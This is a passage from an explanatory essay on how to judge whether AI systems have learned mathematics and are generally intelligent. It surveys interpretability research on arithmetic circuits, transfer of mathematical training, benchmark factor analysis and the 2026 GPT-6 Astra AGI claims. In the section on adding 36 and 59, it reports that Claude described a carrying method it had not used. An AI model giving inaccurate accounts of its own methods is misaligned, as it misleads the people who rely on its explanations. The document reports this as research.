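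Chollet's search for tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines is a better way to test for human-level generality than the Einstein Test, because failing such a task shows that a machine lacks an ability most people have. The Einstein Test is more useful as a test of originality, and it would be better with more than one level of difficulty. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions that a model with a 1930 cutoff might come up with on its own, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935, Alan Turing's abstract computing machine of 1936 and Chester Carlson's photocopying process of 1942. Testers could add hundreds of minor results from the same years, some of which several people found independently. A model's success rate on these would show how far its originality extends, long before any model trained on old books is ready to attempt general relativity.

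## Looking inside a system to see what it has learned

A correct answer doesn't always show understanding, even when it was nowhere in the training data. For example, talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, may have written its decoder by understanding inverses or by luck. Researchers can sometimes settle such a question by examining the network. With full access, they can record every number it computes, which nobody can do for the signals in a student's brain during an exam, and they can change any of those numbers and run the network again.

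Developers need this kind of research as much as outside judges do. According to Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's developers do not understand how its models do most of what they do.

### Reading signals, changing them and tracing circuits

A network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and passes a new list to the next layer. Researchers use probing to find out whether the activations contain a concept. They run the network on many examples, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from them. The probe has to be simple, usually a weighted sum, because a powerful classifier could learn to compute the concept even if the network had not.

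In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) probed Meta's Llama 3 8B as it answered problems such as 226 − 68. Their probes could reliably read the answer only from about layer 16 of 32 onward, so the model seems to work out the answer in its later layers.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. It may not even show that the network represents the concept in question. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for "ends in 1" can succeed by picking up "21". Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, take this example from their study of three open models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. They asked four questions about each concept:

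- Can a probe read it from the activations?
- Do the activations form a definite shape, such as a circle or a helix?
- Does the shape belong to this concept rather than to a related one?
- Does changing the shape change the answer?

Probes could read the concept in 89% of cases. But of the 1,330 cases in which Kumar and colleagues could check whether the shape belonged to the concept, only 46 passed all four tests. They consider this count conservative because each test has a strict threshold. Shapes from a related concept affected the answer about as often as the other shapes did, so a case that failed was not necessarily irrelevant to the calculation.

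The last question requires an intervention. A researcher can switch off part of a network, or replace that part's activations with those from a different problem. Suppose the model is working on "226 − 68 =" and the researcher inserts one component's activations from "21 + 17 =". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that component helps determine the answer. By repeating this for every component, researchers can find a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their problems.

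### Addition on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains one small network almost completely. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, the task on which a stored table did no better than chance. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

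The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The method it had learned resembles turning the hand of a clock with 113 hours. To add *a* and *b*, you turn the hand by *a* hours and then by *b* more, and anything beyond a full turn drops out. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle, and combines two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

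cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here *p* is 113, and the frequency *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the clock each step goes. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle, k(a + b − c)/p turns, is a whole number of turns. Since *p* is prime and *k* is smaller than *p*, this happens only if *p* divides a + b − c, which makes *c* the correct remainder.

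For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, because 9 is one 7 with 2 left over. With k = 1, the angle for c = 2 is (9 − 2)/7 = 1 turn, and its cosine is 1. For c = 3, the angle is 6/7 of a turn, and its cosine is only 0.62.

| Possible answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
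| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Combining frequencies matters much more with 113 possible answers, since at any single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores.

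Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network. It did no better than chance without the five frequencies, and slightly better than before without all the others. They also found that the clock method formed gradually while test accuracy was still low. During training, the network first stored the answers, then developed the clock method alongside them, and finally removed the stored answers. A judge who tested the network just before this last stage would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples.

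Nobody gave this network any trigonometry, but people did choose its architecture and a training rule that penalises large parameters. Grokking did not occur without such a rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting values favour some frequencies over others. According to research reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can also lead to a different method for the same task.

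Networks can also learn a complete method for ordinary addition. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer that learned to add long numbers. The researchers fully verified its method, then inserted the transformer into a larger untrained network and trained the combined network to subtract too. The combined network used much of the addition circuit for both tasks.

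### How Claude added 36 and 59

Language models are much harder to interpret, partly because a single neuron often has several unrelated functions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using an approximate copy in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9". The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, they tested the results by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

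To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other found the last digit, using a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The stored fact works like an entry in the IBM 1620's add table, but the model acquired it through training.

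When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But the trace showed that it had used the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text. A judge therefore can't rely on a model's own account of its method.

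The trace covers only what the model does when it has to answer at once. A model that writes out its working can write down the digits it carries, as a child does.

The feature for "6 + 9" was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model had learned something general about last digits rather than a list of sums.

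But this kind of tracing often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes.

### A bag of narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in four open language models and found a less orderly method of doing arithmetic, which they call a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to an even first number, a particular remainder or a pattern of digits. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they make 158 the most likely one.

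Researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to rules like these. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other rule neurons. In one model, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to reduce accuracy almost to zero. More rules applied to the problems the models got wrong than to those they got right, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems they got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support.

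Nikankin and colleagues place this method between memorising and following an algorithm. That seems right, though the method is closer to an algorithm than this suggests. Claude's two paths are also partial rules that together determine the answer. The clock network adds up five scores, none of which alone puts the right answer far ahead. Its advantage is that one formula covers every pair of numbers, whereas Llama's rules apply unevenly and don't guarantee that the right answer will score highest.

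The input format may also have led the model to learn narrow rules. Llama 3 receives any number up to about 1,000 as a single token, so its input has no separate digits to line up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such a model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute each carry before it writes the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens and units add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the answer begins with 6. They found that the model's activations track a quantity like this 1.51, which the model in effect rounds down to get the carry.

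The model's estimate of the carry is slightly noisy, so errors are common when the estimate is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. Pushing the activations toward a larger carry made the model write the next digit up, and a smaller push was enough in the borderline cases. The model was better at adding up each column than at estimating the carry. Combining a probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, while combining the true column sum with a probe's reading of the carry did so only 90.5% of the time.

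*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) suggests that a model's arithmetic does not depend on how the problem is written. The researchers gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons that served all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying those neurons' activations from the success into the failure corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The model already had the arithmetic it needed, but the wording had not activated it properly.

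*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports largely separate circuits for arithmetic and language in five models. The models used similar circuits to calculate 2 × 1 + 3 whether the problem was in digits or words, but different ones to spell out the same expression without calculating it. At least for simple arithmetic, this counts against Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that language models, unlike people, have no clean division between language and reasoning.

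These studies do not yet form a single account, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open". The models studied are also smaller or older than those that proved new theorems in 2026, and none of this research explains how a model finds a proof.

### Board positions and chess concepts

Board games let researchers compare a network's activations with a board position they know exactly. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, the researchers could still read what was on each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations for a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

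A probe's results depend on which features the researcher tests for. Nanda and two colleagues later showed that simple probes worked much better when they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" than as "black" or "white". The network predicts moves for each player in turn, so whose disc it is matters more than its colour. A researcher who had tried only colours could have concluded that Othello-GPT had no simple representation of the board.

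Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that their Othello networks recovered only "enough of" the board to choose a move. Their transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. But when they further trained similar networks to write out the whole board, the resulting boards often contained mistakes yet allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

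Even so, the transformer had learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves. After further training to identify which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that had not first learned to predict moves.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero, which had learned without human games, for human chess concepts. As Nanda and colleagues summarise the results, AlphaZero learned many of these concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. AlphaZero could not have picked up these ideas from chess books, as a language model might have, so this is one of the best examples of a learned representation that matches a human concept. But such probes cannot find concepts that nobody has thought of, so they may miss much of what makes AlphaZero strong.

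### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also produced the best-known example of a network that predicts well without learning the law behind its data. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

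The researchers then trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model had already been using the law, it should have needed only a few examples, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas, much as BACON did, found a different law in the model's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

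General language models, whose training data includes many discussions of Newton's law, also did badly on a smaller version of the test. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that it was a force. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. Evidently, being able to state the law did not ensure that they would apply it here.

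The transformer may have failed partly because of how the experimenters presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the published model and found that it had learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. They trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable.

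The number of earlier positions a network could use determined what it learned. In a network that could use 100, probes could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. In a network that could use only two, the reverse was true. In effect, the first network had learned Kepler's description of orbits and the second had learned Newton's. The first network also predicted positions more accurately.

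Liu and colleagues regard the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter and the Newtonian one as closer to a physicist. This seems to undervalue Kepler's ellipses, which were a real discovery and the better tool for this task. The Newtonian network's designers also built in part of the answer by limiting it to two successive positions, which are enough to predict the next one in Newton's mechanics. And because Liu and colleagues relied on probes, they showed that the force was present in the activations but not that the network used it.

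The original result is still a warning, because the model's near-perfect predictions of orbits were poor evidence that it could answer other questions about the same planets.

### Whether the method should count

One could require a system to have the right internal representation before crediting it with learning a domain, because any test covers only some of the problems it might face, and the system's method determines how it will do on the rest. A judge who knows how Qwen3-4B handles carrying can predict that it will have trouble with sums like 333 + 333 + 333 = 999, which is just short of needing another carry. A random test might include too few of these sums to reveal the weakness.

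But a domain often has more than one right representation. Networks can learn modular addition in different ways, and an orbit can be represented as an ellipse or as the result of a force. People also use different methods, and a teacher gives the same mark to students who work out 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, by adding 60 and taking away 1, or by adding 30 and 50 first and then 15.

Human arithmetic also seems to combine estimates with stored facts. *Two Mental Calculation Systems* (1991), by Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen, describes a patient with brain damage who accepted 2 + 2 = 5 but readily rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He could no longer calculate exactly, but he still had a rough sense of how large the answer should be. Claude may not add as people do, but its mixture of estimation and memorised facts is no reason to deny that it can add.

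People do not always describe their methods correctly either. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) gave children problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, where the answer is simply the first number. Most of the children began answering too quickly to have done the calculation, but still said they had. If we do not fail children for this, we should not count Claude's mistaken account of its method against its arithmetic, although the mistake is a good reason to distrust its explanations.

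An adult who estimates in everyday life can usually switch to a general method when estimating no longer works, such as adding two twenty-digit numbers column by column with a pencil. A system that has only a set of rules for numbers up to 1,000 has no such method to switch to, so it has learned much less. A judge can check for this difference without looking inside the system, by giving it much longer numbers and letting it write out its working.

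A learned-competence test should therefore require correct answers over a wide range of problems, not a particular representation. Inspecting the system is most useful for choosing those problems, because it can reveal weaknesses that nobody would otherwise think to test. The judge still needs the record of how the system got its parameters, as with AdderBoard's hand-set adders.

Outside judges usually cannot inspect a commercial model's activations, but they can use the idea behind the orbit experiment. Once a system has solved the usual problems in a domain, they can define a new quantity that depends on the same underlying structure, give the system a few examples, and see whether it works out the rest.

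## Whether competence in one domain shows general intelligence

Suppose a system has solved mathematical problems that it can't have read about, with no built-in module doing the work, and has also coped with new quantities that the judge made up. It is fair to say that this system has learned mathematics. To conclude that it is generally intelligent, a judge needs three more premises:

1. Mathematics requires abilities that most other thinking also requires.
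2. The system learned mathematics by acquiring those abilities, and not through a shortcut that works only in mathematics.
3. The system can use those abilities in other domains, or can learn to.

### The case for mathematics

Christian Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, argued that mathematics includes anything people can specify precisely, so checking a computer program or working out the consequences of a physical model is mathematical reasoning. A system that could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics could probably cope with any formalised science. Szegedy thought such a system would be a "convincing demonstration" of AGI, but one engineered to do well in a single area of mathematics would not.

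His test also includes more than proving theorems. He wanted machines to learn by autoformalization, which means translating ordinary mathematical writing into a language that a proof checker can verify. Mathematical papers leave assumptions unstated, refer to textbooks for basic terms and sometimes use one word in several slightly different senses. To translate them, a system has to resolve these ambiguities, so it must understand a good deal of natural language.

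Finding a hard proof also takes more than following rules. In principle, a program could find any proof by listing every possible sequence of deductions, shortest first, until one ends with the theorem. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so this works only for very short proofs. A prover that does better must have some way to identify promising steps. For long proofs, it also has to plan which intermediate results to prove, and it may need to invent a concept that simplifies the problem. The mathematician George Pólya argued that people guess a result and the outline of its proof before they can prove it, using analogy and experience much as they do in the rest of life.

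### The case against

A task that requires general intelligence in people may not require it in machines. People once hoped that skill at chess would show general intelligence, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Mathematics is a much better candidate than chess because its areas call for very different methods, so a machine is less likely to succeed through a narrow technique, though it still could.

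A model's mathematical ability may also be a poor guide to how well it handles tasks that lack the exact feedback available in mathematics. Szegedy's plan depends on this feedback, since his system would generate several translations of a statement and try to prove or refute each one. No program can check in the same way whether a business plan is sound or a letter of condolence is tactful.

Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, a sceptical response to Szegedy, reports that the mathematician Jean-Michel Kantor asks whether a computer could come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture, let alone prove it. Henri Poincaré reached this question about three-dimensional spaces partly by learning from serious mistakes in his earlier papers. Kantor's challenge is a good objection to the claim that a system has mastered all of mathematics,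 but a weaker objection to calling the system intelligent, because almost everyone would fail it, as they would the 1911 test.

The most direct evidence against inferring general intelligence from competence in one domain is that AI systems have uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a benchmark in which models play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly, and Epoch AI found little evidence that they improved with experience. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years. Newer models may do better at the game, but AI systems could evidently do research-level mathematics before they could improve at a board game with practice, as most human players can.

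### How much a pass should change a judge's mind

The argument depends on how common general systems are and how often general and narrow systems pass the test, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are general and 90 are narrow, and that 90% of the general systems and 30% of the narrow ones pass a mathematics test. Then 9 general systems and 27 narrow ones pass. A quarter of the 36 that pass are general, so a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to 25%.

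The pass rate of narrow systems makes a great difference:

| Narrow systems that pass | Probability that a system that passes is general |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 3% | 77% |

If narrow systems pass a test as often as general ones, the result is no evidence of whether a system is general, however hard the test is. Built-in solvers and leaked answers let narrow systems pass, so excluding them makes a pass stronger evidence of general intelligence.

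In the original example, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. One general system and 63 narrow ones fail, so a system that fails has less than a 2% chance of being general.

A judge can also add a test in a second domain. If 90% of general systems and 30% of narrow ones pass it, regardless of how they did in mathematics, then about 8 systems of each kind pass both tests, and the probability that a system passing both is general rises to 50%. But if the narrow systems that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at programming too, a programming test will eliminate few of them. So the second test should be in a domain where a system specialized in mathematics would probably fail.

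Nobody knows the real pass rates. Researchers can, however, train a model on mathematics and measure what happens to its other abilities.

### Whether mathematical training helps elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means that it learned to imitate worked solutions, in this case from a larger model. These are their scores on some of the tests, in per cent:

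| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The two trained copies score within three points of each other on the MATH500 mathematics test, but the imitating copy became worse at programming while the other improved. The imitating copy also lost much of its ability to follow instructions. No one could have predicted these differences from the MATH500 scores alone.

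Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models using a transferability index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. If a model improves by 40% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere, its index is 25%. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains, though those trained by reinforcement learning transferred more. The index can mislead because relative gains are very large when a model starts from a very low score. The reinforcement-learning copy has an index of about 80% for other reasoning tasks, but most of that comes from the planning test, on which it started at 10.7%.

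Low starting scores cause a similar problem in *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 mathematics problems raised its score on difficult science questions from 10.7% to 19.6%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have become better at giving its answer in the required form rather than transferring what it learned from mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model scored 43.4% on a subset of these questions both before and after mathematical training.

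Transfer to programming is more convincing. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, mathematical training raised the model's score on one set of programming problems from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training contained almost no programming. It also raised the model's win rate on one conversation benchmark from 4.3% to 29.9%, but training on open-ended chat instead, with a second model scoring the answers, raised it to 61.2%.

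The chat-trained model also scored 79.2% on MATH500, almost the same as the 79.8% of the model trained on mathematics. Chat training is unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the base model had probably learned most of it from its original training text, and either kind of further training made it use what it knew. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compressed the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model by a factor of nearly 15,000 on average and still kept 84–97% of the trained models' accuracy. This provides some support for the explanation, because changes that can be compressed so much have little room for new mathematical knowledge.

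Other results give less support to the idea that training on mathematics builds general skill. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six training domains and found mathematics among the least transferable. Training on tables improved performance on simulation tasks by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 points for training on mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that its largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a kind of logic puzzle as they trained further on mathematics.

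Mathematical training therefore seems to help with closely related tasks such as programming, while its effect on other tasks depends on the method and the model. These experiments used small models and all added mathematics at the end of training, so they don't show how much a model gains from the mathematics in its original training text.

### One factor behind many scores

A high score in mathematics might indicate other abilities even if mathematical training does little to improve them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying quantity can account for. Several groups have applied this method, or the closely related principal component analysis, to language models' scores.

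| Analysis | Models | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* (2026) | 156 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) | 19 | 90% |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews the Ilić and Gignac study and an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors, which it describes as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Those factors were correlated, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) comes from only five benchmarks, two of them in mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten benchmarks and interprets its result partly as a criticism of those benchmarks, since many may measure the same thing.

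Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly reports that a single dimension approximates models' scores on 39 benchmarks well. It calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. A separate Epoch AI analysis found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. So a model's rank in mathematics is a good but imperfect guide to its rank in other domains.

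This is evidence that mathematical ability can predict other abilities, but it has three limits. First, a correlation across models does not mean that one ability produces another. Older children are taller and know more words, but teaching a child words does not make the child taller. Newer language models likewise tend to have more parameters, more data and better training, which improve many skills at once. Epoch AI points out that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations for this reason.

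Second, the analyses cover language models trained on a broad range of text. They do not cover AlphaGeometry or the 62-parameter adder, which would break the pattern. A high mathematics score is therefore good evidence of other abilities in a broadly trained system, but much weaker evidence in one trained mainly for mathematics.

The third limit is that factor analysis cannot detect a gap that all the models share, because it works on differences between models. If every model scores zero on a test of long-term memory, the test adds no variation and has no effect on the common factor. The factor can therefore account for 90% of the variation in the available scores even though every model lacks an ability as important as long-term memory.

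### Whether people are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, reject the assumption made so far that people are the standard of generality. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that we think of ourselves as general because we can't see our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever. They consider him good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, because he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write.

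Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

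Human intelligence has limits, but ordinary usage doesn't require "general" to mean "unlimited". A general hospital, for example, does not treat every illness. Programs have beaten Carlsen at chess, but people wrote those programs. The ability to build tools for tasks we are bad at is a kind of generality that a list of unaided skills will miss.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a sequence begins 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Half of all possible continuations have 0 next and half have 1, so a method that uses the pattern does no better on average than one that doesn't. But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of them are random. In our world, patterns usually continue, so one method can be better than another at nearly everything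 people care about.

They conclude that, in practice, specialised systems will outperform general ones, because an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to do either job as well as a specialist. AlphaFold supports their argument. In mathematics, however, general language models scored higher at the 2025 olympiad than the specialised AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had a year earlier, although on different problems.

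Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure this by how fast a system learns new skills. On this view, mastery of mathematics is little evidence of such intelligence unless we also know how quickly the system learned it and how quickly it could master something else. But speed of learning also varies with the task, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so evaluators would still have to choose what to test.

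### General with respect to which tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* gives a formal argument that such a choice is needed. It defines a system's generality as its average performance over a weighted distribution of tasks, within a fixed budget of time, memory and other resources. Changing the weights can change whether a system counts as general. Suppose a system scores 90% in mathematics and 40% on everything else, and the pass mark is 70%. The system passes if mathematics has 80% of the weight, because its average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%, but fails with an average of 50% if mathematics has only 20%.

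The paper's proof that generality is relative uses the extreme version of this, putting all the weight either on a task that a system does well or on one that it does badly. The theorem is correct, but it applies equally to students, whose marks depend on what is in the exam. Teachers deal with this by agreeing on a syllabus, and they still accept that a student can be good at school.

A second theorem concerns fragility. The definition allows a system to fail a small share of tasks, say 5%. If the system fails any task, giving that task enough weight in the distribution will push the failure rate over the limit. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can overturn a claim of AGI, but its proof doesn't establish this. With a 5% limit, the proof has to give the failed task more than 5% of the weight. A smaller change is enough only if the system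 was already close to the limit.

The paper also shows that a system's average over the least favourable distribution is its score on its worst task. Requiring a good average under every distribution would therefore require a good score on every task, which no person could achieve. A more sensible approach is to choose several distributions that reasonable people might accept, such as school subjects, paid work and everyday problems, and check whether the verdict holds under all of them. A mathematics test alone uses only one distribution, with all the weight on mathematics.

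The theorem of Zhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It uses a model's results on its training problems to calculate a minimum for the model's expected accuracy on new problems of the same kind. A similar guarantee for a different kind of problem requires a sample of those problems with known answers, so somebody has to test the model in the other domain.

### A system that learned and a method that can learn

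As with the 62-parameter adder, it matters whether a claim of generality is about a finished system or about the method that trained it. AlphaZero's training method produced a separate network to master each of Go, chess and shogi, and the chess network can't play Go. Together, the three results are good evidence that the method is general across board games, but no evidence that any of the networks is.

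*When Domains Interact* shows the same difference in a language model. After training on mathematics, the model solved 30.3% of a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The same base model solved 97.7% when it was instead trained on such puzzles by the same method. The method could therefore teach logic, but the model trained on mathematics had not learned much of it.

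A method that can teach each domain separately may also fail to combine them in one system. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science questions. After it was then trained on mathematics, its science score fell by about a third, to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8% in science. People forget things too, but studying one subject does not usually make them lose a third of what they know about another.

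In all these experiments, people collected the new problems, chose the reward and ran the training. A person who changes careers does much of this work alone. A judge could check whether a finished AI system can do the same by testing it before and after it studies a textbook and exercises in an unfamiliar domain, with no retraining by its developers. The domain should have little in common with mathematics, and the judge should test the system's mathematics again at the end. If the system improves only after its developers retrain it, the improvement is due to the training method and the people who used it.

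## A claim judged step by step: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang said Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post in which he gave the number as 300,000.

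Neither man said what he meant by AGI or how anyone could check whether it had been achieved. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

### What the word used to trigger

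The contract was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") gives its history. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to technology developed afterwards. The original contract did not define AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, a profit of around $100 billion. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration.

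In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced these terms with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. Before the change, a panel would have had to examine the evidence for a formal declaration. By the time of Astra, five months later, OpenAI could announce AGI without giving anything up or having to convince anyone.

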